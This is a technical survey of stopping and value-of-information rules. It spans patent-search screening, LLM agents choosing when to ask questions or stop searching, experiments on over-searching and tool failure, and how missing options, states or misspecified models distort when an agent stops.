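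The agent's model is unstable at first, so Xie and colleagues didn't allow any rule to stop a search during the first 20 trials. In the harder simulated problems, they also averaged the stopping signal over 20 trials. With these precautions, 584 of 600 runs on six benchmark datasets stopped before the limit of 200 trials. The rule often failed to stop in time when a different method chose the trials, because that method could keep skipping the settings that were still worth trying.

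### Screening documents for a decision

People searching large document collections have traditionally stopped when they reach a recall target, a fixed share of all the relevant documents. This makes sense in a lawsuit, where one side may have to hand over nearly everything relevant. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) argue in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* that it makes less sense when the reader only needs the documents to make a decision.

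Their first example is a search for prior art, earlier publications that would make a patent invalid. An adviser reads a ranked list of documents and then recommends filing or abandoning the application. One relevant document is enough to settle the matter, and finding 20 more adds nothing. The payoffs are:

| | Prior art exists | No prior art exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abandon | +B | −Lᵣ |
| File | −L_g | +G |

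If b is the adviser's probability that prior art exists, abandoning is better when b exceeds

q\* = (G + Lᵣ) / (B + L_g + G + Lᵣ)

and the value of perfect information is

EVPI = min{ b(B + L_g), (1 − b)(G + Lᵣ) }

The calculation is the same as for the batch. Below q\*, the adviser would file, so perfect information helps only if prior art exists, in which case it turns a loss of L_g into a gain of B. Above q\*, the adviser would not file, so perfect information helps only if no prior art exists.

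Fletcher and Stevenson then let ρ be the probability that the next document is relevant and c the cost of reading it. Their rule is

keep reading if ρ × EVPI > c

In the patent search, the chance that the next document is relevant is ρ = b × p, where b is the current probability that prior art exists and p, the hit rate, is the chance that the next document is relevant if it does. The hit rate is estimated from the ranking scores of earlier searches. Each irrelevant document lowers b, and lowers it more if that document's hit rate was high.

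They tested the rule on 1,000 patent documents, half with prior art in the collection and half without. They scaled the payoffs so that B, G, L_g and Lᵣ add up to 1, and set the cost of a document at 0.001. These are the results for a cautious adviser who abandons only if the probability of prior art exceeds 0.8:

| Stopping method | Documents read | Correct decisions | Average payoff after reading costs |
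| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fletcher and Stevenson's basic rule | 3.4 | 89.1% | 0.225 |
| A learned rule trained to reach recall targets | 31.1 | 94.6% | 0.208 |
| Fixed budget | 100 | 95.8% | 0.142 |
| Statistically certified recall target | 2,148 | 100% | −1.898 |

The basic rule found only 7.9% of the relevant documents but had the highest payoff of the four. The last row looks dramatic mainly because payoffs are small relative to the price of reading. Even an adviser who was always right and read nothing would earn only 0.25 on average, so any method that reads more than 250 documents must lose money at this price. The basic rule's advantage over the learned rule is much smaller.

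Fletcher and Stevenson's second example is a medical review to decide whether to adopt a diagnostic test. The test is worth adopting if it detects more than 75% of cases, and each relevant study shifts the estimate of that rate a little. The basic rule was less successful here. With the same cautious threshold and a cost of 0.0001 per document, it earned 0.188, compared with 0.210 for a fixed budget and 0.223 for a version of the rule that reads documents in batches. For a reviewer willing to adopt the test on weak evidence, the fixed budget was best, at 0.236 against 0.196 for the batch version.

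Fletcher and Stevenson suggest that batches help because several studies together may change a decision when one would not. But their batch formula just adds up ρ × EVPI for the next K documents and compares the total with K × c, so it doesn't calculate the value of several studies together. This is the same as comparing the average with c, which another of their versions already does, and that version earned only 0.186. Apart from the batch size, the only difference is that the batch version reads all K documents before checking again, so its advantage probably comes from not stopping partway.

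### An error in the screening formula

The rule depends on the inequality EVSI ≤ ρ × EVPI, where EVSI is the expected value of reading the next document. Fletcher and Stevenson's only argument for it is that a single observation can't be worth more than perfect information. That proves EVSI ≤ EVPI, but it doesn't justify multiplying by ρ.

In the patent search, the inequality is false. Suppose all four payoffs are 1 in size, the probability of prior art is 0.25 and the hit rate is 0.5. The adviser would file, for an expected payoff of 0.5. The next document is relevant with probability 0.125, and then the adviser abandons and earns 1. Otherwise the probability of prior art falls to 1/7 and the adviser files for an expected 5/7. Reading the document first therefore gives

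0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 5/7 = 0.75

so the document is worth 0.25. EVPI is 0.5, and the supposed upper limit is 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625, only a quarter of the true value. If the document costs 0.1 to read, the rule tells the adviser to stop and give up an expected gain of 0.15.

The formula counts the adviser's belief twice. Below q\*, EVPI is already b(B + L_g), which includes the chance that prior art exists. Multiplying it by ρ, or b × p, includes that chance again. The correct value is p × EVPI. The mistake grows as the adviser reads irrelevant documents and b falls. In the experiment with the cautious adviser, it has this effect:

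| Probability that prior art exists | Hit rate needed under the published rule | Hit rate at which the next document pays for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 5% |

Above q\*, the formula can instead overstate a document's value. If the probability of prior art is 0.75 in the example with payoffs of 1, an irrelevant document lowers it only to 0.6, so the adviser abandons regardless of what the document contains. The document is worth nothing by itself, but the formula gives 0.1875. Reading on might still be right, since a second irrelevant document could change the decision.

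In the medical review, the inequality holds if a study is equally likely to have usable data whether the diagnostic test is good or bad. A document without usable data then leaves the reviewer's belief unchanged, and one with usable data, which appears with probability ρ, can't be worth more than EVPI. The patent search is different because finding a relevant document is itself the evidence that prior art exists.

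Fletcher and Stevenson don't address the problem elsewhere in the paper, but their experiments put an upper limit on the loss it caused. The cautious adviser scored 0.225 out of a possible 0.25, so a corrected rule could add at most 0.025 per patent. That adviser's only mistakes were failures to find prior art, which occurred in about 22% of the cases where it existed. The learned rule halved these failures, but the extra reading lowered the score by more than the better decisions raised it. A corrected rule would allow further reading only when the next document's hit rate justified it.

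The corrected rule for the patent search is that once b is below q\*, the adviser should keep reading while p × EVPI exceeds c. If hit rates decline down the ranking, as Fletcher and Stevenson assume, each irrelevant document lowers the value of reading the next, and a relevant one ends the search. The problem is then monotone, so this one-step rule does as well on average as full look-ahead.

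## Language-model agents deciding when they know enough

In the patent search, Fletcher and Stevenson wrote down the payoffs, and the hit rates came from earlier searches. An agent built on a large language model usually starts with less. If a user tells it to "book a flight to London", it has no list of what the user might want and no probabilities for each possibility. To calculate whether a question is worth asking, the agent has to get at least the probabilities from the language model.

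Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, do this in four steps:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. For each question the agent could ask, the model predicts how a user with each of those wants would reply. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice, which keeps the number of possible replies small.
3. The agent adds each possible reply to the conversation in turn, and the model states its probabilities again.
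4. The agent finds the best action after each reply, averages the payoffs, and subtracts both the payoff from acting now and the cost of asking.

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a net value above zero.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants the cheapest flight and a 40% chance that the user wants a direct one. The right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so booking the cheapest flight now has an expected value of 0.6. The agent could first ask whether a layover is acceptable. If users who want the cheapest flight would say yes 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time, the agent would book correctly 90% of the time after asking, which raises the expected value by 0.3. If asking takes 0.05 off the value of the booking, the agent should ask once and then stop whatever the reply, because a second, equally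 reliable question would add 0 after a yes and only 0.04 after a no.

### How well the estimates work

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind, for a payoff of 1
- diagnosing which of 15 diseases a patient has, for a payoff of 10
- predicting which of three flights a user will prefer, given that user's five earlier choices
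- buying a product online after the researchers had removed details from the request.

The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers tuned the alternatives to each task and cost. The main alternatives asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a set level of confidence. With a confidence threshold, an agent stops at the same level of confidence whether it is identifying an animal or a disease. The value-of-information agent kept asking about the disease for several more rounds because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much.

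The headline gain of 1.36 points comes from a test of Gemini on the two guessing tasks together:

| Cost of a question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information agent | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

At the highest cost, the best alternative was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate estimates would do at least as well on average, since it would ask only questions whose expected benefit exceeded their cost. The model did worse, which suggests that it overestimated the value of its questions.

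The third step is one place where this could happen. Good's theorem assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, which requires its later beliefs to average out to its current ones. A language model that simply states new probabilities need not meet this condition. In the flight example, suppose every possible reply raised the model's belief in the cheapest flight from 0.6 to 0.8. The method would give the question a value of 0.2, even though the agent would book the same flight whatever the reply.

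The probabilities may also be poor. Dong and colleagues found them reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) had one model question another in games of 20 Questions. They found that uncertainty calculated from the model's output probabilities hardly fell as the questions were answered. They instead counted the answers that remained plausible, using past cases to set the cut-off so that the true answer would be included at least a chosen share of the time. This gave better guesses with fewer questions. But the count measures uncertainty, so it counts two diseases separately even if they have the same treatment.

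Another way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they vary. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) does this with five answers from GPT-4.1 in a small demonstration. A model that makes the same mistake all five times will still look certain. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) identifies well-calibrated probabilities as key to an agent's choice between exploring further and committing.

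Dong and colleagues' method also looks only one question ahead, so it has the weakness of any one-step rule. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) studies when an agent should stop acquiring tools. It compares the payoff from stopping now with the best payoff at any later point. In hindsight, this comparison correctly labels each decision to stop or continue, but the agent has to predict that label without knowing which tools the task requires.

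### Searching too much and asking the wrong things

Most agents don't calculate the value of asking a question or running a search. They decide when to stop based on their training and the prompt. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) allowed OpenAI's o4-mini between 0 and 19 searches per question. The first search improved accuracy the most. Accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while the cost per correct response kept rising.

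They also tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Searching raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, it lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, so the average decline among the other models was smaller.

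Training can encourage needless searching. Many search agents learn by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so unnecessary searches don't lower it. *SAAS* (2026) reports that under such training, the share of searches made after the model already had enough evidence rose to about 50%.

Agents that need information from people have the opposite problem. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. An optimisation program measured how much each missing fact mattered by the worst-case loss from the safest plan an agent could make without it. If one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, the loss is zero and asking can't improve the decision. In one task, an early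 return time for vehicle 1 changed the best plan, but a similar limit on vehicle 2 didn't.

Four leading models produced first plans that were impossible to carry out on 5–28% of tasks when they received every fact at the start. That rose to 58–98% when they had to ask for the facts, even though they were told that the first plan would count. Stopping too early explains only part of this. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't, so they were barely selecting questions by their value. On large tasks, asking more questions didn't fix the first plan.

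### Training a model to stop

A designer can instead train the stopping decision directly. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this for medical interviews. It starts with simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each question and answer, a separate model attempts a diagnosis 50 times, which gives a success rate for that point in the conversation.

Liu and colleagues then looked for a single question and answer that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled that point "terminate". They replaced the last question with a less useful one that left the success rate below 30%, and labelled the new conversation "continue". The two conversations have the same length and differ only in the last exchange, so the model can't learn to stop based on length. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on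 the explanations and labels.

A model trained on ordinary conversations had learned to become more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, regardless of what the patient had said. CaRT stopped closer to the points where the diagnosis became much easier, and had a higher success rate than asking a fixed number of questions. Its advantage shrank on skin diseases, which were not in the training data, but the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary conversations did worse there than asking a fixed number of questions.

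The explanations had a mixed effect. On 102 conversations, half of them ready for a diagnosis, the model trained only on contrasting pairs chose correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the full method, which included explanations, and 56.7% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model trained without explanations had fitted its final layer too closely to familiar cases. When they trained a new classifier on each model's internal activity, the full method did better, at 77.4% against 64.5%, but this test used only about 30 conversations.

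CaRT trains a model to judge whether it has enough evidence, which differs from judging whether more evidence is worth gathering. In a version with further reinforcement learning, the model loses reward for stopping whenever the success rate is below 50%, even if no remaining question could help. Under a value-of-information rule, the model would stop in that case.

Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, train an agent to stop searching when searches are no longer productive. They score each search's results for novelty and usefulness to the question. If the score stays below a threshold for several searches in a row, the controlling software inserts a message telling the agent to stop. If the agent tries to answer when its recent searches have been useful but it still gives the correct answer a low probability, the software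 tells it to search once more. These messages are phased out during training, so the trained agent has to stop without them.

Across seven sets of questions, the method scored 8.6 percentage points higher than Search-R1, an earlier search agent, with a 3-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 9.4 points higher than the weaker of two versions of Search-R1 and 4.7 points higher than the stronger one. The method also controls how much of each document the agent reads. Removing only the control over stopping and continuing lowered the smaller model's average from 41.1% to 38.0%.

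Xiong and colleagues also tested the stopping points themselves, by forcing one extra search or removing the last one:

| Question set | Accuracy when the agent stops by itself | With one more search | Without the last search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

The agent's last search was well worth making on average, and another would have done slight harm even if it had taken no time or compute. Compared with an agent trained without the controls, it made fewer searches on Natural Questions (1.6 instead of 2.0) but more on HotpotQA (2.4 instead of 1.8), where an answer requires facts from more than one document.

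### Judging a result useless and searching again

An agent may search for too long because it doesn't recognise that its results are useless, or it may recognise this and continue anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) distinguished these explanations using a search tool that they could make fail. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The agent had eight actions, including its answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from a different question. The tool worked throughout some runs and failed throughout others. In other runs, it recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result on, so neither giving up at once nor persisting to the end was always right.

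After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. This exchange stayed in the copy, so it couldn't affect what the agent did next. The models called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of them also recognised a paragraph with the needed facts as useful 77–98% of the time when they first saw it, so they weren't calling everything useless. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which recognised such paragraphs 57% of the time.

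Their actions were another matter. This is how often each model chose to answer after judging five results in a row useless:

| Model | Questions with five useless results in a row | Questions it then answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |

Otherwise they usually searched until they ran out of actions. When the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 questions right, because it often knew the answer without the tool. The three smallest models would have been right 15–17% of the time if they had answered immediately, but at most 7% if they had continued.

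The models may still have been following their own estimates, because after a useless result a new query might work or the tool might recover. Zhang and colleagues therefore also asked the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered now. Some of these estimates were badly wrong. Qwen3-8B, for example, overestimated the value of continuing. But even where their own estimates favoured answering, Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of 595 points and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

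An agent that should stop searching may misjudge the evidence it has, misjudge the value of further evidence, or judge both correctly and keep looking anyway. Better probability estimates would help with the first two failures but not the third.

### Evidence or the clock

Changing the prompt can make an agent stop earlier, but the agent may then be responding to the number of steps it has taken instead of the evidence. These two causes are hard to tell apart when a tool fails from the start, because every step adds another useless result. For example, an agent that always answers at its sixth action will appear to be responding to the five failed calls before it.

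Zhang and colleagues solved this by comparing decisions at the same step. In one group, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful, so its current run of useless results was shorter. Their measure is

Δ = chance of answering in the first group − chance of answering in the second

An agent that stops at a fixed step or a deadline is equally likely to answer in either group, so Δ is zero. If longer runs of useless results make an agent stop, Δ is positive. A negative Δ can be reasonable, since an agent with some useful evidence may be ready to answer. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of each further useless result separately from that of earlier useful ones. For the three smallest models without added instructions, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by 0.01 to 0.02.

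They then tried several changes to the prompt, and finally took the decision away from the model:

| Change | Δ for Qwen2.5-7B | Δ for Llama-3.1-8B | Δ for Qwen3-8B | Δ for Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| State the limit of eight actions | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| State the rule: answer after five useless results in a row | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
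| State a price of 0.05 per call, with 1 for a correct answer | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Show a running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |
| Enforce the rule with software | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The original prompt didn't mention the limit on actions or any cost, so continuing to search could have been reasonable. Stating the limit made the smaller models answer, but mostly on their last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to 16, these models shifted from answering on the eighth action to answering on the sixteenth. They made about twice as many calls to a failing tool and gained nothing.

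The smaller models waited until the deadline to answer, even though the stated penalty for calls should have been enough to stop them sooner. Based on the original runs, they would make about 2.5 more calls after five useless results, for a total penalty of about 0.13. Continuing would then earn less than zero on average, compared with at least 0.15 for answering.

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the price differently. When the tool was failing, it answered 98.5% of the questions. Across all conditions it scored 66.3%, about 5 percentage points more than with the enforced rule on the same questions. But its Δ was only 0.01, which the researchers estimated from when the tool failed rather than from the model's judgments. The price made the model stop earlier whether or not the results had been useless.

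Other changes made models stop too soon. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before acting, it answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing tool, up from 11%. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of the time before seeing any real result.

The strongest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. But it still used all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The gap may well narrow further in stronger models, though Qwen3-32B did little better than models a quarter of its size.

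### Enforcing the rule from outside

Under the enforced rule, the software that runs the agent counts the useless judgments. After five in a row, it removes the search tools, so the agent can only answer. This limits how long the agent can search, but not which decisions it takes on.

The positive Δ in the last row of the table is there by design, so accuracy is a better test. With a failing tool, every model gave more correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, rose from 40% to 51%. Averaged over all conditions, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 5's gain of 2.2 points was too small to rule out chance. Doubling the limit on actions did not change when the agents stopped. In a second task, checking factual claims, accuracy rose by 13 to 20 points for the three smallest models.

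Some of the benefit came from making the agents answer. Accuracy still improved when the software received "useless" signals at random steps, at each model's usual rate, and the agents' real judgments added only 1.1 to 2.9 points. A program that counted how many of the question's words appeared in the result did about as well as those judgments. For several models, stating the limit on actions produced accuracy as high as or higher than the enforced rule did, but the three smallest models then made more calls to a tool that always failed.

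Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five calls per question. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the enforced rule would score lower than just stating the limit. The software can avoid most of these calls by searching the agent's written reasoning for phrases that dismiss a result. This kept accuracy within about one percentage point of the original rule for three of the four open models, but it failed for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely writes down a judgment.

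The rule is much cruder than a value-of-information calculation because it stops after five useless results regardless of how much a correct answer is worth or how likely the tool is to recover. Zhang and colleagues chose five because it worked best on practice questions, where the tool either recovered after at most three failures or never recovered. When they tested a tool that recovered after five failures, the enforced rule made the agent answer just before the results became useful, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points.

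## When the list of options or the model is wrong

The manager's calculations assume that shipping and scrapping are the only options, that every batch is either good or bad, and that parts fail at known rates. If any of this is wrong, the manager can follow the stopping rule exactly and still stop at the wrong point. Leaving out an option can make an agent stop too early, because it has fewer ways to use what it learns, but it can also make the agent go on for too long.

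### Missing options

Suppose the factory can return a batch and claim against the supplier of its raw material. The claim pays 50 if the batch is bad and costs 100 if it is good. Or suppose that there is no claim, but a dealer will pay 20 for the batch whatever its condition. Each option changes what the manager should pay for evidence:

| | Ship or scrap only | With the supplier claim | With the sale at 20 |
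| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of perfect information | 60 | 75 | 56 |
| Value of the first test | 29 | 31 | 24 |
| Value of a second test after a pass | 10.8 | 10.8 | 14.4 |
| Value of a second test after a failure | 0 | 10.8 | 0 |

A manager who doesn't know about the claim will learn too little. If each test costs 8, this manager scraps the batch after one failure. But a second failure would make the claim worth about 41, so another test is worth buying.

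A manager who overlooks the option to sell may pay for too much information. Suppose the only evidence available is an inspector's report, which costs 58 and reveals the true state. If the manager considers only shipping and scrapping, the report seems worth 60, so the manager buys it and ends up with 12 on average. Selling the batch without inspecting it would have brought in 20.

*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives the general condition. A new option makes every observation at least as valuable as before, at every starting belief, exactly when the option is refining. An option is refining if it is best at some beliefs and a single existing option was best at all of those beliefs. The claim is refining because it is best when the probability of a good batch is below 1/3, where the manager would otherwise scrap. The sale isn't refining because it is best at every probability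 below 0.733, so it replaces scrapping completely and also replaces shipping between 0.667 and 0.733.

To see why this matters, let D be the amount that the new option adds to the manager's best expected payoff at a given belief. Then

change in the value of an observation = average D after the observation − D before it

The claim adds nothing at the starting belief of 0.7 or after a pass, but it adds 8 after a failure, which happens a quarter of the time. It therefore raises the first test's value by 0.25 × 8 = 2. The sale adds 10 before any test, since the manager can have 20 instead of 10. It adds nothing after a pass and 20 after a failure, an average of 0.25 × 20 = 5, so it lowers the test's value by 10 − 5 = 5.

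For the change never to be negative, D has to be convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A refining option meets this condition because D is zero except where the option replaces a single old one, and there it rises in a straight line. If an option replaces two old ones, D has a peak or a shoulder at the belief where those two used to tie, which is also where evidence used to matter most. At a belief of 2/3, even a faint clue would have decided whether the manager shipped or scrapped the batch, but with the dealer's offer the manager sells it either way.

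Whitmeyer gives the example of a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. At first the doctor can only put on a cast or do nothing. Adding surgery as an option makes all information more valuable, because surgery is best only when the doctor is confident that the bone is out of place. Adding a course of exercises doesn't have this effect, because exercises are better than nothing for a fracture but worse than rest for a sprain. They become the doctor's choice when the diagnosis is uncertain, and small pieces of evidence no longer change the treatment.

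An option that isn't refining can still make some observations more valuable. After a pass, the option to sell raises the value of a second test, because if the part fails, the manager can sell the batch for 20 instead of scrapping it for nothing. Whitmeyer also proves that removing options can't make all information more valuable at every belief, as long as the removal matters and at least one remaining option was sometimes best on the full list. So an incomplete list can undervalue every observation at every belief, but under these conditions it can't overvalue all of them. The exception is a missing option that beats everything on the list in every state. If the dealer offered 120, the manager should sell at once, and evidence that seemed valuable without the offer would be worth nothing.

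These results cover how much information is worth, but not which information the agent will gather. When there are only two states and the agent can design its own observations, adding a refining option leads it to gather at least as much information as before. With three or more states, the new option may lead the agent to investigate a different question, so a missing option can also lead it to investigate the wrong one. The theorem also applies if the agent adds the option itself.

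### Missing states

An agent may also be unaware of a possible state of the world. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) compares the benefit of learning which state is true with the benefit of considering every state. He proves that, apart from effects of scale, the two add up to the same total whatever the agent's options are.

The two-state case in Quiggin's 2013 working paper fits a stallholder who can stock sunscreen, umbrellas or both, when sun and rain are equally likely. Stocking only the right product earns 100, and stocking only the wrong one earns nothing. A stallholder who never thinks of rain stocks only sunscreen and averages 50. One who thinks of both but has no forecast can divide the money evenly, and one with a perfect forecast always earns 100. What an even split earns depends on the products:

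| Earnings from an even split, in either weather | Value of awareness | Value of information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 80 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 |

The value of awareness is what the stallholder gains by considering that it might rain, and the value of information is what a forecast then adds. Awareness brings most of the benefit if a mixed stock sells well in any weather, but it helps little without a forecast if a mixed stock sells badly.

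This is a problem for a stopping rule because the unaware stallholder can't see either value. Someone who takes sunshine for granted will calculate that a forecast is worth nothing, even in the first row, where it is worth 50.

*The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can even harm an agent that is unaware of some possibilities. The agent has correct probabilities for everything it is aware of and understands its options and their payoffs. But what it is aware of depends on the state of the world, so its awareness carries information about that state, which the agent misreads.

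Such an error can cost an agent money. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in box A, B or C. A bet on C wins 1.5 if the prize is there and loses 1 otherwise, so without evidence the agent should decline. Now suppose that someone tells the agent that B is empty when the prize is in A, tells it that A is empty when the prize is in B, and sends it a note when the prize is in C. An agent that knows about the notes would bet only when it received one, and would earn 0.5 on average. An agent that has never thought of notes draws no conclusion when none arrives. If it hears that either A or B is empty, it considers the other two boxes equally likely and bets on C. It now bets every time and loses 0.17 on average, when it would have lost nothing without the information. Good's theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because it assumes that an agent learns exactly which result has occurred.

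An agent that becomes aware of something new has to revise a list of states that Bayes' rule takes as fixed. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) builds the list from the available acts and their possible consequences. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences make four states. Discovering a third consequence increases the number to nine, and discovering a third act instead increases it to eight. People can also discover that a familiar act has a consequence they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. Since the doctors saw no link between the water and the disease, they would have put no value on checking the bowls.

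Karni and Vierø's rule for revising beliefs lowers the probabilities of the old states by the same proportion, so their relative odds stay the same. Suppose the manager learns that some batches have a hidden defect that appears only after months of use, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The probabilities of a good batch and an ordinary bad one then fall from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.63 and 0.27, which keeps their ratio at 7 to 3. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new state should get.

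Suppose shipping a batch with the hidden defect loses 500, and such parts pass the usual test as often as good ones. The manager should then scrap an untested batch. One pass is no longer enough to justify shipping, so the value of the first test falls from 29 to 0. At 8 per test, none of the usual tests are worth buying, because the manager would need at least two passes to change the decision and even unlimited testing would be worth only 13. A check for the hidden defect would be worth about 31, because ruling the defect out would make the usual tests worth buying again. A manager who doesn't know about the defect buys the usual test instead of this check.

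An agent may know that its list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) represents this with an extra consequence that means "none of the above". The agent can give this consequence a probability and an estimated payoff. But full look-ahead requires a complete plan that will still look best after a discovery, and the agent can't write one. It has to work from estimates and plan again when something new turns up.

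### Choosing evidence with a wrong model

A model can also be wrong when it includes every option and every important possibility, though some of these errors do limited harm. *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* (2016) proves that, under a smoothness condition, when active learning starts from slightly wrong probabilities, the loss in guaranteed performance is at most proportional to the distance between the assumed and the true starting probabilities.

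A wrong assumption about how the world produces evidence can do more damage, because the agent uses its model first to choose the data and then to learn from them, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. In one of their experiments, the true relationship is the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² plus noise, but the learner assumes a straight line.

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 4. If the relationship were a straight line, measuring at the two ends would be most informative. But the curve has a height of 1 at both ends and rises to 3 in the middle. A learner that measures only the ends will fit a flat line at 1, and more measurements there will only make it more confident. Evenly spread measurements would give a flat line at about 2.3, which is still wrong but has a sixth of the average squared error.

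Tang and colleagues tested a method that favours informative points but penalises samples unlike the cases the model will later be used to predict. On the curve, it predicted better than choosing points for information alone or at random. The best method in all three of their experiments also favoured points where errors from limited data would partly cancel the errors built into the model. In two of the experiments, that method collected the least representative data, so representative sampling can't fully explain why some methods predict better.

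Faulty measurements can mislead the search too. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) simulated a search for two objects that emit signals. When the model was correct, the standard method took measurements close to the objects and found them. When some readings were corrupt and the model did not account for them, the same method explored the wrong places and failed to find the objects. A method that gave less weight to suspicious readings found both.

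An agent with a wrong model may also never finish learning. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, describe a seller who considers only two hypotheses about customers. Under one the high price is best, and under the other the low price is. Neither is true. With prices and profits scaled to simplify the algebra, the average profits are:

| Price | If the first hypothesis were true | If the second were true | In reality |
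| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

When the seller charges the high price, the real profit of −1.3 is closer to −3 than to 1, so the evidence favours the second hypothesis. She eventually switches to the low price, where the evidence favours the first. At the middle price both hypotheses predict the same profit, so she learns nothing about which is right.

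A sufficiently impatient seller eventually settles on the middle price for good, while a sufficiently patient one never settles on a price, because she always expects to gain from finding out which hypothesis is true. The middle price is the best of the three, so the patient seller loses an extra 1 per period, on average, gathering evidence that can never answer that question. If one hypothesis had been true, enough patience would have led her to the best price. The impatient seller does better here only because she happens to stop learning at the best price.

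### The self-sealing stop

The impatient seller's profits are a sign that her model is wrong. Both of her hypotheses predict an average profit of 0 at the middle price, but she averages −0.3. Bayes' rule only moves probability between her two hypotheses, though, and this result doesn't favour either. Fudenberg and colleagues also note that because profits are noisy, any sequence of them is possible under her model, so nothing she sees rules it out.

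An agent that stops observing doesn't get even this much warning. If its model wrongly implies that further evidence doesn't matter, the agent has no reason to collect the evidence that could expose the mistake. The learner that measures only the ends of the curve is in this position, since all its data fit a straight line. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) contrasts a decision maker that generates its own data by acting on a wrong model with the usual situation in econometrics, where the data come from outside.

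The manager faces the same problem after two parts pass. Under the model, a third test is worth only 0.15, so the manager ships the batch. But if the machine often slips out of adjustment halfway through a run, many batches will be half good and half bad, a possibility the model leaves out. If both tested parts came from the first half, they will probably pass, and the manager will never test a part from the second half, whose failure would have been a surprise.

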